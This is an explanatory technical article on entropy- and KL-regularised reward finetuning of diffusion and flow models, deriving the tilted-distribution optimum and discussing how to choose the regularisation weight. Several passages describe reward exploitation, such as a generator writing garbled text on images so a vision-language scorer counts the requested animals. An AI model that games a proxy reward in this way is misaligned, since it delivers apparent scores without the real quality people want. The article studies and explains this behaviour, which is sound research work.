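# Entropy-Regularised Control in Generative Model Finetuning: Reward Exploitation and the Trade-off Between Reward and Diversity

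## Pretrained generators, learned rewards and how finetuning exploits them

Entropy-regularised control is a method for finetuning generative models, which are neural networks that produce images, molecules, text or other data by random sampling. These models first learn to imitate a large dataset. Developers usually want something narrower, such as images that people find attractive or proteins that glow brightly, so they finetune the model to produce samples that score higher on a reward function. The reward function is usually a second neural network, fitted to a limited set of human ratings or laboratory measurements, and it makes mistakes. Finetuning on the score alone tends to produce samples that exploit those mistakes and resemble one another. Entropy-regularised control still rewards a high score but subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time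 Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach for diffusion models, the kind of generator behind many image-making systems.

### How a diffusion or flow model produces a sample

A diffusion model turns noise into data gradually, refining coarse structure into fine detail, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts it. Sampling begins at time t = 0 with x_0, an array of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and ends at t = T with the finished sample x_T. In between, the array follows a stochastic differential equation:

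dx = f(t, x) dt + σ(t) dw

The drift f is a neural network's output and gives the direction in which to move the current array. The term dw stands for Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and the noise level σ sets its size. A computer follows the equation in short steps of length h, often about fifty of them for an image:

x_{t+h} = x_t + h f(t, x_t) + σ(t) √h z

with a fresh Gaussian array z at each step. Many papers count time the other way, with data at 0 and noise at T. The distribution of finished samples from the pretrained model has the name p_data, because a perfectly trained model would reproduce the distribution of its data.

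The drift comes from studying the opposite process. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a tutorial, start from a clean training sample and let it decay by the equation dx = −½x ds + dw. This shrinks the sample while adding noise, and after a long time s only a standard Gaussian remains. A classical result on reversing such equations supplies the drift that undoes the decay, with σ = 1:

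f(t, x) = ½x + ∇ log q_{T−t}(x)

Here q_s is the distribution of training samples that have decayed for time s, and the gradient ∇ log q, called the score, points towards places where noisy samples are denser. No formula is known for the score of natural images, but it equals an average over all the clean samples that could have decayed into x. The quantity being averaged is a simple vector that points from x towards the shrunken clean sample. Least-squares regression recovers averages of this kind, so developers can train a network to predict the noise in artificially noised samples and compute the score from its predictions.

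In flow matching, the network learns a velocity field that carries the noise distribution to the data distribution deterministically, without the jitter (*Diffusion Models*, 2025). In the simplest version, with T = 1, training draws a straight line from a noise array to a data sample and fits the velocity to the difference between them. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) writes diffusion and flow models as one stochastic differential equation in which σ is free. Raising σ adds jitter, but a matching term in the drift compensates for it, so the distribution of x_t stays the same at every time. A flow model is the case σ = 0, where the initial noise fixes the whole sample because no further randomness enters after the first draw, as *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) notes of the deterministic sampler.

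### Finetuning on reward alone

The simplest form of reward finetuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them to raise the average reward E[r(x_T)], with no other term in the objective. In 2023 several groups applied this to Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, in two ways.

Policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, needs only the reward's value. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used it in their algorithm DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats sampling as a series of decisions. The state is the partly denoised image together with the time and the text prompt, the action is the next and slightly cleaner image, and the reward comes only at the end. The exact probability of a finished image is out of reach for a diffusion model, but each single step is a draw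 from a Gaussian whose mean and variance are available, so its log-probability has a simple formula. The gradient of the average reward is then the average, over sampled trajectories, of

r(x_T) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t+h} | x_t)

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice one generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more probable. Black and colleagues first normalise the scores for each prompt, so steps towards a below-average image become less probable. Their better-performing variant makes four updates per batch of 256 images and clips each update to keep it small. The clipping limits the distance from the model of the previous round. It places no limit on the distance from the pretrained model, and small moves add up over many rounds.

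The second route uses the reward's gradient. If the reward is a neural network, its gradient gives the change in each pixel that would raise the score, and the chain rule carries this information back through the sampling steps to the weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) named the method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) developed the closely related AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. A naive implementation stores the intermediate results of all fifty steps, which Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate takes about a terabyte of memory. Both groups avoid this by training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights and recomputing intermediate results as needed. One DRaFT variant differentiates through only the last K steps. Clark and colleagues found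 that this improved training as well as saving memory, since gradients through the full chain tended to explode. The information in the gradient makes training very fast, and they report a speedup of more than 200 times over DDPO on one aesthetic score.

Methods that raise the score quickly also reach the point where the score stops being a good guide sooner. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through the whole chain, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. They then chose the number of steps to differentiate through at random for each update. Clark and colleagues finetuned on 45 animal names and saw the images improve at first, then converge on very similar high-reward pictures.

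In the DDPO paper, Black and colleagues finetuned an image generator to draw a specified number of animals, with a reward from LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. After enough finetuning, the generator stopped drawing the right number and instead wrote garbled text on the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. The reward rose because LLaVA read the text as the requested number. To avoid this, they picked by hand the last version of each model saved before it began to deteriorate.

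### Why the proxy is wrong where finetuning goes

The turtles are a case of reward exploitation: finetuning raised the learned score through its errors, with no gain in the quantity that the score stands for. Uehara and colleagues separate the two quantities in their notation. The ground-truth reward r* is what people care about, such as the actual fluorescence of a protein. The proxy reward r is a function fitted to n labelled samples by least squares:

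r = argmin over r′ in F of Σ_i (r*(x_i) − r′(x_i))²

where F is the set of functions that the chosen network can represent. If the labelled samples come from p_data, then under mild conditions standard theory bounds the error with high probability:

E_{p_data}[(r*(x) − r(x))²] = O(√(Cap(F)/n))

with Cap(F) a measure of how flexible the set F is. More labels make the proxy better. But the average on the left runs over p_data, and it says nothing about samples that p_data almost never produces.

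A one-dimensional example shows how a learned reward can fit its data well and still mislead an optimiser. Let the ground-truth reward be r*(x) = 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and let the labelled samples be spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. With plentiful data, the best straight-line proxy is r(x) = x + 1/6. Its mean squared error on the interval is 1/180, small enough to pass most tests. The proxy has a slope of 1 everywhere, so an optimiser that can choose any x keeps increasing it. At x = 3 the proxy has risen to 3.17, while the ground-truth reward has fallen to −3. If the search were restricted to the interval, it would stop at x = 1, the true optimum, even with the same faulty proxy.

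The same thing holds for any finetuned distribution p. Its average proxy reward splits into two parts:

E_p[r] = E_p[r*] + E_p[r − r*]

Training raises the sum, whether the gain comes from the first part or the second. Once real improvements become hard to find, overestimates are the easier source of further gains. The number of images a reward could overestimate is enormous, because almost all arrays of pixels are unlike anything in the training data. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues connect the artefacts of reward finetuning to adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that fool a neural network. Clark and colleagues produced such examples on purpose by finetuning Stable Diffusion so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The animals kept the shape of mice but acquired cat-like texture.

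Uehara and colleagues describe the danger in terms of the support of p_data, the region where its density is above zero. This is an idealisation, since a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives every array some density. In practice, the boundary lies where samples become so rare that the labelled set contains none. Developers can move this boundary by scoring the finetuned model's new samples and refitting the proxy. The problem is worst when no new labels can be added, and in their tutorial Uehara and colleagues warn about overoptimisation only in this setting.

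A reward can mislead even without statistical error. Black and colleagues also rewarded images for being hard to compress, as measured by file size, which can be computed exactly. The model learned to produce high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. More labelled data would not have helped, because file size does not measure whether the result is still a picture. If we take r* to reward images that are hard to compress and still show the animal, file size is a proxy for r* that is accurate enough on ordinary photographs but badly wrong on noise.

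### Loss of diversity with a perfect reward

Reward finetuning also reduces the diversity of generated images, even when the proxy has no errors. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, distinguish semantic collapse, where images lose recognisable content, from diversity collapse, where images become too similar to one another. Uehara and colleagues call both "reward collapse", but a remedy for one may not fix the other.

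Suppose the proxy equals the ground-truth reward, and three images have rewards of 9.0, 8.9 and 8.9. A model that produces each a third of the time earns 8.93 on average, while a model that produces only the first earns 9.0. The average reward of any mixture is at most the reward of its best member, so repeating a single best output always attains the maximum. If several outputs tie for best, producing one of them earns as much as producing them all. Finetuning may stop well before the model repeats a single output, but every step that raises the average pushes it in that direction. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic scorer during training, but the images converged even when the dropout rate was 95 per cent. We would expect this if maximisation itself causes the collapse, rather than a particular flaw in the scorer.

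Loss of diversity may not matter to a designer who needs one picture, but it does to a biologist choosing proteins to make in the laboratory. Uehara and colleagues point out that good experiments call for a range of candidates. A range also gives some protection against errors in the proxy, since a hundred copies of one protein will all fail if its predicted fluorescence is wrong.

The problem persists in newer algorithms. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a family of methods that train up to about fifty times faster than DDPO's step-by-step approach. They still list reduced diversity and drift from the pretrained model as consequences of pursuing reward alone.

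### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy-regularised control penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the finetuned model p from the pretrained model q. This divergence, KL(p||q), is the average of log p(x)/q(x) over samples x from p. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when p often produces samples that q rarely produces. It is related to the entropy of p, which is the average of −log p(x) over the same samples. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

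For example, a pretrained model might draw a cat 90 per cent of the time and a dog 10 per cent when given the prompt "a pet". The table gives both quantities for four possible finetuned models, using natural logarithms.

| Finetuned model (cat / dog) | Entropy | KL from pretrained model (90 / 10) | KL from uniform distribution (50 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0 |
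| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 2.303 | 0.693 |

The last column always equals log 2 minus the entropy, so penalising divergence from the uniform distribution is the same as giving a bonus for entropy. This penalty pulls the model towards equal shares of cats and dogs. Kang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning uses such entropy bonuses to encourage exploration.

"Entropy-regularised" here refers to the middle column, the relative entropy against the pretrained model. Uehara and colleagues consider the uniform alternative but reject it because they also want samples to stay near p_data, where the proxy is accurate. The choice matters more for images than for two outcomes because nearly every array of pixel values is static. A pull towards the uniform distribution would therefore draw samples towards static, and so towards inputs for which the reward model has no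 labels. If the objective instead subtracts α times the divergence from p_data, where α is a positive weight, its optimum is a reweighted copy of p_data called the tilted distribution.

The table shows the drawback of this choice. The penalty is 2.303 for switching entirely to dogs but only 0.105 for dropping them, although both changes remove all variety. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises producing what the pretrained model seldom produced and lightly penalises omitting something rare, so it protects diversity only indirectly.

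### Measuring diversity

Entropy would be a natural measure of a model's diversity, but calculating it requires the probability of each finished sample, which diffusion models do not readily provide. Experimenters measure distances between samples instead. Uehara and colleagues average the distance between pairs of independent samples, and the result depends heavily on the choice of distance.

The diversity measure for DNA and protein sequences is the mean pairwise Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It ignores function, so two proteins that differ at one critical position count as nearly identical. The mean can also be high when a model produces few different sequences. A model that produces AAAAAAAA half the time and CCCCCCCC the other half has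 a mean distance of 4, although it produces only two sequences. A model that fixes five of the eight letters and varies the other three freely produces 64 different sequences, but its mean distance is at most 2.25.

For images, Kang and colleagues report two distances that rely on neural networks. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the internal features of an image-recognition network at matching positions in the two pictures. Changes of layout, colour or texture can therefore raise it even when the subject stays the same. DreamSim is a newer distance whose developers trained it to agree with human judgements of visual similarity. It assigns each image a feature vector z of length 1, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Passaro and colleagues show that the average over pairs reduces to

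diversity = 1 − ‖E[z]‖²

so the measure depends only on the length of the average feature vector. A model that alternates between two images with perpendicular vectors scores 0.5. So, very nearly, does a model with a thousand different images whose vectors all stand at 60 degrees to one another.

These averages also depend on which samples are paired. A model that generates the same image every time it gets a given prompt will still look diverse if the pairs come from different prompts. Only repeated samples from the same prompt reveal the collapse. None of the three distances measures quality. Strings of random letters are far apart under Levenshtein distance, and a diverse set of images may have little in common with images from the pretrained model.

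Finetuning can also exploit a diversity score if it is part of the objective. Clark and colleagues added the LPIPS distance between images in the same batch to their reward to try to prevent collapse. When they gave this term a large weight, the measured diversity rose, but the aesthetic score fell and the images were overly stylised.

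## The regularised objective and what its weight does

Uehara and colleagues begin from a problem about distributions, leaving aside for the moment how a diffusion model produces its samples. Among all possible distributions p of finished samples, find the one that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − α KL(p||p_data)

The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is the KL divergence from the pretrained model, multiplied by a positive regularisation weight α. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and α converts nats into units of reward. For a model that takes text prompts, p and p_data are the distributions of outputs for one prompt, and training averages J over prompts.

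Suppose the pretrained model produces a particular output once in a thousand samples, and the finetuned model always produces it. The divergence is then log 1000, or 6.9 nats, so the penalty is 3.45 units of reward at α = 0.5 and 1.73 at α = 0.25.

### The optimum

The maximiser has an explicit formula. Define the tilted distribution as

p_tilted(x) = p_data(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z, with Z = E_{p_data}[exp(r(x)/α)]

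It multiplies each pretrained probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and dividing by Z makes the results sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, write out the divergence of an arbitrary p from it:

KL(p||p_tilted) = E_p[log p(x) − log p_data(x) − r(x)/α + log Z]
= KL(p||p_data) − E_p[r(x)]/α + log Z

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

J(p) = α log Z − α KL(p||p_tilted)

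The term α log Z is the same for every p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So J has exactly one maximiser, the tilted distribution, and its maximum value is α log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives essentially this proof. The proof does not depend on what x is. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the identity once to finished samples and once to the random noise from which the generator makes them, with the same Z in both cases.

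The proof requires Z to be finite, as *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states explicitly. Z is always finite if the reward is bounded, but it can be infinite otherwise. For example, if the pretrained model is a standard Gaussian and the reward is x²/2, Z is infinite for every α ≤ 1. Widening the finetuned distribution then raises the reward at least as fast as it raises the penalty, and J has no maximum.

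The identity also gives the shortfall in J of any model p, which is exactly α KL(p||p_tilted). When a network can represent only some distributions, maximising J therefore selects the one with the smallest divergence from the tilted distribution. It also follows that if a model diverges from p_data no more than the tilted distribution does, and its average reward is at most ε lower, then its divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/α. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a similar result for language models. When α is small, the bound is weak, and models with nearly the same J can differ considerably.

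### The Bayesian reading

Language-model developers use the same objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's preferences between texts, then finetune the language model to score well on it. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most RLHF implementations in 2026 include a KL penalty against a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training.

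Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the pretrained model as the prior and the factor exp(r(x)/α) as the evidence. In their derivation the reward is never positive, so exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that x meets some standard. For example, if r(x) is the log-probability that a text x is inoffensive, the posterior at α = 1 is the distribution of the pretrained model's texts given that they are inoffensive. The objective J is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, and raising that bound to approximate the posterior is a standard method called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for whole trajectories of an AI agent's states.

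In these terms, α sets the strength of the evidence. Since exp(r/0.5) = exp(r) · exp(r), halving α from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as observing the evidence twice, independently. A large α makes the evidence weak, so the posterior stays near the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the effect of a strong penalty as a modest update.

Korbak and colleagues conclude more broadly that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for finetuning language models. Maximising reward without the divergence term produces a degenerate model. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with the term. Korbak and colleagues infer that both methods succeed because they match a target distribution, and they recommend treating the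 choice of target separately from the method of approximating it.

The separation is useful, but it does not determine which target to choose. When the reward is a log-probability, Bayes's rule fixes α at 1. But when the reward is something else, such as an aesthetic score from 1 to 10, no rule of inference determines how much evidence one point provides. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers limited guidance in such settings. Their perspective also does not correct a faulty proxy, because errors in the evidence carry over into the posterior.

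### The weight as an exchange rate

The effect of α is easier to follow through its inverse, λ = 1/α. At λ = 0 the tilted distribution is the pretrained model, and as λ grows the reward counts for more. Differentiating log Z with respect to λ gives the mean of r under the tilted distribution, and differentiating again gives the variance of r. So the mean reward rises at the rate

dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

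where both quantities belong to the tilted distribution at the current λ. Substituting that distribution into the definition of the divergence gives KL = λE[r] − log Z, and by the product rule

dKL/dλ = E[r] + λVar(r) − E[r] = λVar(r)

The ratio of the two rates is 1/λ = α, so at the optimum α is the reward gained per extra nat of divergence. At α = 0.5, increasing the divergence by 0.01 nats raises the reward by about 0.005 units. *BRAT* (2026), which concerns language models, states the same relations as integrals, with the total gain in reward equal to the area under the variance curve from 0 to λ.

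The reward gained per unit of divergence is therefore very high near λ = 0, where the distribution is close to the pretrained model, and it falls steadily as λ grows. At each λ, no distribution can achieve more reward than the maximiser of J without also diverging more, since it would then have a higher J than the maximum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a sweep over the weight as tracing the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. A developer could instead cap the divergence and maximise reward under that cap, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* does. The solutions for different caps form the same one-parameter family.

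For small λ the variance has hardly changed from its value under the pretrained model. The reward gain is then about λVar(r), and the divergence is about ½λ²Var(r), an approximation that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). Eliminating λ gives

gain in reward ≈ √(2 Var(r) · KL)

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained in their Bayesian account. The square root follows if the model passes close to the tilted distributions as it trains and the variance of the reward stays roughly constant. Neither condition is guaranteed, so this is at best part of an explanation.

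The same differentiation works for any other quantity. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* gives the general rule: as λ rises, the mean of a quantity H under the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. With the ground-truth reward r* as H, this becomes

dE[r*]/dλ = Cov(r*, r)

Raising λ never lowers the mean proxy reward, because the derivative of that mean with respect to λ is a variance, but it can lower the mean ground-truth reward, whose derivative is a covariance and may be negative.

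### A four-output example

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs. The proxy reward matches the ground-truth reward for three of them and is far too high for the fourth, which the pretrained model almost never produces.

| Output | Pretrained probability | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.001 | 3 | 0 |

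This proxy would look good in testing. Its mean squared error over the pretrained model's samples is 0.009, all of which comes from D. A set of a hundred labelled samples would have a 90% chance of containing no D.

At α = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the probabilities of B and C by e and that of D by e³, then divides everything by Z = 1.705. The next table gives the results for three weights. The effective number of outputs is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy.

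| Model | KL from pretrained model | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | Mean ground-truth reward | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| α = 1 | 0.14 | 0.012 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.102 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 3.2 |
| α = 0.25 | 5.80 | 0.879 | 2.75 | 0.12 | 1.6 |

As α decreases down the table, mean proxy reward keeps rising, but mean ground-truth reward peaks and then falls sharply. At first, ground-truth reward rises by 97 per cent as much as proxy reward, because the covariance of the two rewards under the pretrained model is 0.239 and the variance of the proxy is 0.246. Early on, the model mostly replaces A with B and C. As A runs out, the remaining gains in proxy reward come from D. Ground-truth reward reaches its maximum of 0.748 at α ≈ 0.53, where the covariance is zero, and any smaller weight lowers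 it.

The change between α = 0.5 and α = 0.25 is abrupt. At α = 0.5, a model that always produced D would get a reward of 3 and a penalty of 3.45, for a score of −0.45. The tilted distribution scores 0.69. At α = 0.25, the penalty halves and the same model scores 1.27, close to the optimum of 1.31. Halving α to 0.5 improved the ground-truth reward, but halving it again to 0.25 removed most of that reward.

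Diversity rises before it falls. The effective number of outputs first increases from 2.5 to 3.2, because 60 per cent of the pretrained model's samples are an output with no reward, and moving some of that probability to B, C and D evens out the shares. The number falls later, as D crowds out the rest. In general, a little tilting raises the entropy whenever the reward tends to be higher on outputs that the model produces less often. At α = 0.5, however, D makes up a tenth of the samples and adds to the measured diversity, even though it has no ground-truth value.

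How much protection does the rarity of a bad output give? Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar model in which the answer is a formula. It has one good output and a set of bad ones, which the pretrained model produces with total probability ε and which the proxy overrates by a margin γ above the good one. Under the tilted distribution, the bad outputs take more than half of the probability when

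α < γ / log((1 − ε)/ε)

For γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.145. Making the bad outputs a thousand times rarer about halves it, to 0.072, because the threshold depends on rarity only through its logarithm. An error that no realistic sample of labels would reveal can therefore still dominate at that lower weight.

### Small weights and no weight at all

The argument for keeping even a small penalty is that letting α approach zero is different from setting it to zero. Uehara and colleagues point out that as α approaches zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the best output within the support of p_data. With α = 0 from the start, the search covers all outputs, including those outside the support.

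The straight-line proxy from the previous section rises without limit. If the pretrained model samples evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution still stays inside that interval for every positive α, and it concentrates near x = 1 as α shrinks. An output with pretrained probability zero keeps probability zero however high its reward, because the tilt only multiplies the pretrained probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) likewise observes that a language-model method with a target of this form can keep or reweight the modes of the reference model but cannot add any.

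The penalty also matters when several outputs tie for the highest reward. Dymetman studies rewards of 0 or 1, such as a check on whether an answer is correct. With α = 0, all models that always answer correctly are equally optimal, however varied their answers. As α approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches one of these models, the pretrained model conditioned on being correct. This model has the smallest divergence from the pretrained model of any in the group, and it keeps the relative frequencies of the correct answers. In Dymetman's example, five outputs have pretrained probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limit gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

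A network that cannot match the tilted distribution exactly may not end up near this limit. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in the same example. One is correct 93 per cent of the time and spreads its correct answers in the right proportions. The other is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 per cent of samples. The repetitive model's reward is 0.05 higher and its divergence, by direct calculation, is 0.78 nats higher, so it has the higher J once α falls below about 0.064. The exact optimum at such weights still spreads its correct answers in the right proportions.

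The argument from support has a further weakness for diffusion models. Their sampling noise gives every array of pixels some density, so the best output within the support is the best output anywhere, and limiting departures from the pretrained model depends on the size of α. A model that puts all its samples in a region with pretrained probability π has a divergence of at least log(1/π), so the penalty for moving there can be as low as α log(1/π). When α is small, this is small even for very improbable regions. For a region with probability 10⁻²⁰ and α = 0.01, it is 0.46 units of reward. Uehara and colleagues used this value of α in one of their experiments with DNA sequences, where finetuning raised the mean proxy reward from 0.45 to 0.99.

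### A continuous example

A Gaussian case has exact formulas and no hard boundary. Let the pretrained model be the standard Gaussian N(0, 1), and let the proxy reward be

r(x) = −(x − m)²/2

which peaks at x = m. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(r(x)/α) and completing the square gives another Gaussian, with

mean = m/(1 + α) and variance = α/(1 + α)

For m = 3, setting α = 1 puts the mean at 1.5, halfway to the peak, and halves the variance. At α = 0.25 the mean is 2.4 and the variance is 0.2, and at α = 0.1 they are 2.73 and 0.09. As α approaches zero, the samples converge on m, however improbable m was under the pretrained model. This holds even for m = 10, where the pretrained density at the peak is about 5 × 10²¹ times smaller than at the centre.

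The variance does not depend on m. Even at m = 0, where the pretrained model is already centred on the best output, the model loses some diversity despite the penalty, because samples away from the centre score less. This loss comes from the curvature of the reward. With the linear reward r(x) = x, the tilted distribution is N(1/α, 1), so its mean moves further out as α falls while its variance stays at 1. A wide spread of samples is therefore not evidence that the model has stayed where the proxy is accurate.

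Now suppose the proxy peaks at 3, while the ground-truth reward is −(x − 1)²/2, which peaks at 1. The mean ground-truth reward is −1 for the pretrained model. As α decreases, it rises to a maximum of about −0.32 at α = 11/7 (roughly 1.6), then falls towards −2 as α approaches zero. As in the four-output example, an intermediate weight is best, but here the decline is gradual and no single rare output causes it. The best weight is also about three times as large as in that example.

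### Choosing the weight

The weight α has no standard value because its meaning depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, since only the ratio r/α enters the tilted distribution. Adding a constant to the reward does not change the distribution, because the constant cancels against Z. Uehara and colleagues used α = 0.1 for fluorescent proteins but 0.005 and 0.01 for DNA sequences. In Adjoint Matching, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply the reward by λ and leave the penalty unweighted. They use λ = 1,000, 2,500 and 12,500 with the ImageReward reward model, which correspond to α = 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.00008. The protein experiment's larger α does not by itself show that its regularisation was the strongest.

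A more comparable quantity is the standard deviation of the reward under the pretrained model, divided by α. By the approximation above, the divergence is about half the square of this ratio, so a weight equal to one standard deviation should give about half a nat. The estimate is least accurate at small weights, where it would be most useful. In the four-output example, the standard deviation is 0.496, and the estimates at α = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 are 0.12, 0.49 and 1.97 nats, against true values of 0.14, 0.73 and 5.80. The overrated output contributes almost nothing to the variance under the pretrained model, so the estimate barely reflects it.

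The same approximation implies that a shared α will move the model much further on a prompt whose images receive widely varying proxy scores than on one whose images all score about the same. Some of that variation may be real differences in quality and some may be error in the proxy, and α applies equally to both.

In practice, developers try several weights and compare the resulting models. In the Adjoint Matching experiments, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured diversity as the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt, multiplied by 100. It was 56.5 for the pretrained model when sampling without added noise, and 43.1, 39.9 and 37.2 for the three values of λ in increasing order. Scores from a human-preference model not used in training rose from 17.9 to 23.3, 24.1 and 24.5. Most of both changes occurred at the smallest λ. Increasing λ a further 12.5-fold raised the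 preference score by another 1.2 and lowered diversity by another 5.9.

Choosing α by the proxy reward would always favour the smallest weight tried, because the proxy reward at the optimum never falls as α shrinks. Deciding how far to lower α therefore requires an outside measure, such as fresh human ratings, laboratory measurements or a second reward model. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. After about 150,000 training samples, finetuning against one model stopped improving the score from the other. This check is easy to run, but it would miss any errors the two models share, and models fitted to the same kind of data may share some.

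For rewards of 0 or 1, Dymetman proposes choosing a target success rate μ in place of α. If the pretrained model succeeds with probability A, the tilted distribution's success rate satisfies

log(μ/(1 − μ)) = log(A/(1 − A)) + 1/α

Raising the rate from 20 to 95 per cent, for instance, requires α ≈ 0.23. The target rate is easier to interpret than the weight, but it is measured by the checker, so the checker's mistakes affect it.

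One can also omit the penalty and stop training early. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues consider the number of training steps a much more sensitive setting than λ. Each α also defines a specific target distribution, whereas no such optimum is known for a given number of steps. Yet the practical advantage of the penalty may be small. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that, for language models, training with an explicit KL penalty gained more proxy reward at a given divergence than training without one, but no more true reward.

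Whichever method they use, language-model developers monitor the KL divergence during training, and Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. The divergence is easy to estimate because a language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text. A developer can sample some texts, add up each text's log-probabilities under the finetuned model and under the reference model, and average the difference between the two sums. Diffusion models lack such probabilities, so developers cannot compute the KL term in J from finished images this way.

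## Turning finetuning into a control problem

The formula for the tilted distribution gives every output a relative probability, but it does not produce samples. Rejection sampling can produce them. It draws x from the pretrained model, keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. The kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) gives the average number of draws per kept output as exp(r_max/α)/Z. In the four-output example, this average is 12 at α = 1, 102 at α = 0.5 and 879 at α = 0.25.

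The number of draws also grows very fast with the dimension of the data. For the standard Gaussian model with reward −(x − 3)²/2, a weight of α = 0.1 requires about 198 draws per output. Ten such independent coordinates with summed rewards require about 10²³, and an image can have hundreds of thousands of coordinates. If the reward has no upper limit, r_max does not exist, and Tang points out that the known substitute for rejection sampling then needs infinitely many draws on average. Control methods instead alter the sampler so that one run produces a sample from the tilted distribution.

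### Adding the reward gradient at every step

The tilted distribution has the score ∇ log p_data + ∇r/α. Since the pretrained drift already contains a score, it is tempting to add the second term to it at every step:

dx = {f(t, x) + ∇r(x)/α} dt + σ(t) dw

Uehara and colleagues warn that this rule has no justification, because the reward gradient is valid only at the final time. At an earlier time t, the score in the drift describes noisy samples, and a noisy sample could still turn into many different finished ones. The correction has to reflect the rewards of those finished samples, but the rule above uses the reward of the noisy sample itself, which means very little if the reward model was fitted to clean pictures.

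The rule fails even when the reward is meaningful everywhere. Suppose the pretrained sampler is a standard Brownian motion that starts at 0 and runs for unit time, so that f = 0, σ = 1 and the output distribution is N(0, 1). With reward −(x − 3)²/2 and α = 0.25, the tilted distribution has mean 2.4 and variance 0.2. Adding ∇r/α to the drift throughout the run instead gives a mean of 2.95 and a variance of 0.12, so the samples overshoot the tilted mean and are less diverse than is optimal under the objective.

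### The controlled sampler and the cost of control

Uehara and colleagues leave the correction open and let training find it. The finetuned sampler follows

dx = {f(t, x) + u(t, x)} dt + σ(t) dw, with x_0 drawn from ν

The function u is the control, and ν is the distribution of the initial noise, which training may also change. With u = 0 and ν equal to the original noise distribution ν_ini, this is the pretrained sampler. Let P be the distribution of whole trajectories, from x_0 to x_T, under the finetuned sampler, and Q the same under the pretrained one. The objective is

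E_P[r(x_T)] − α KL(P||Q)

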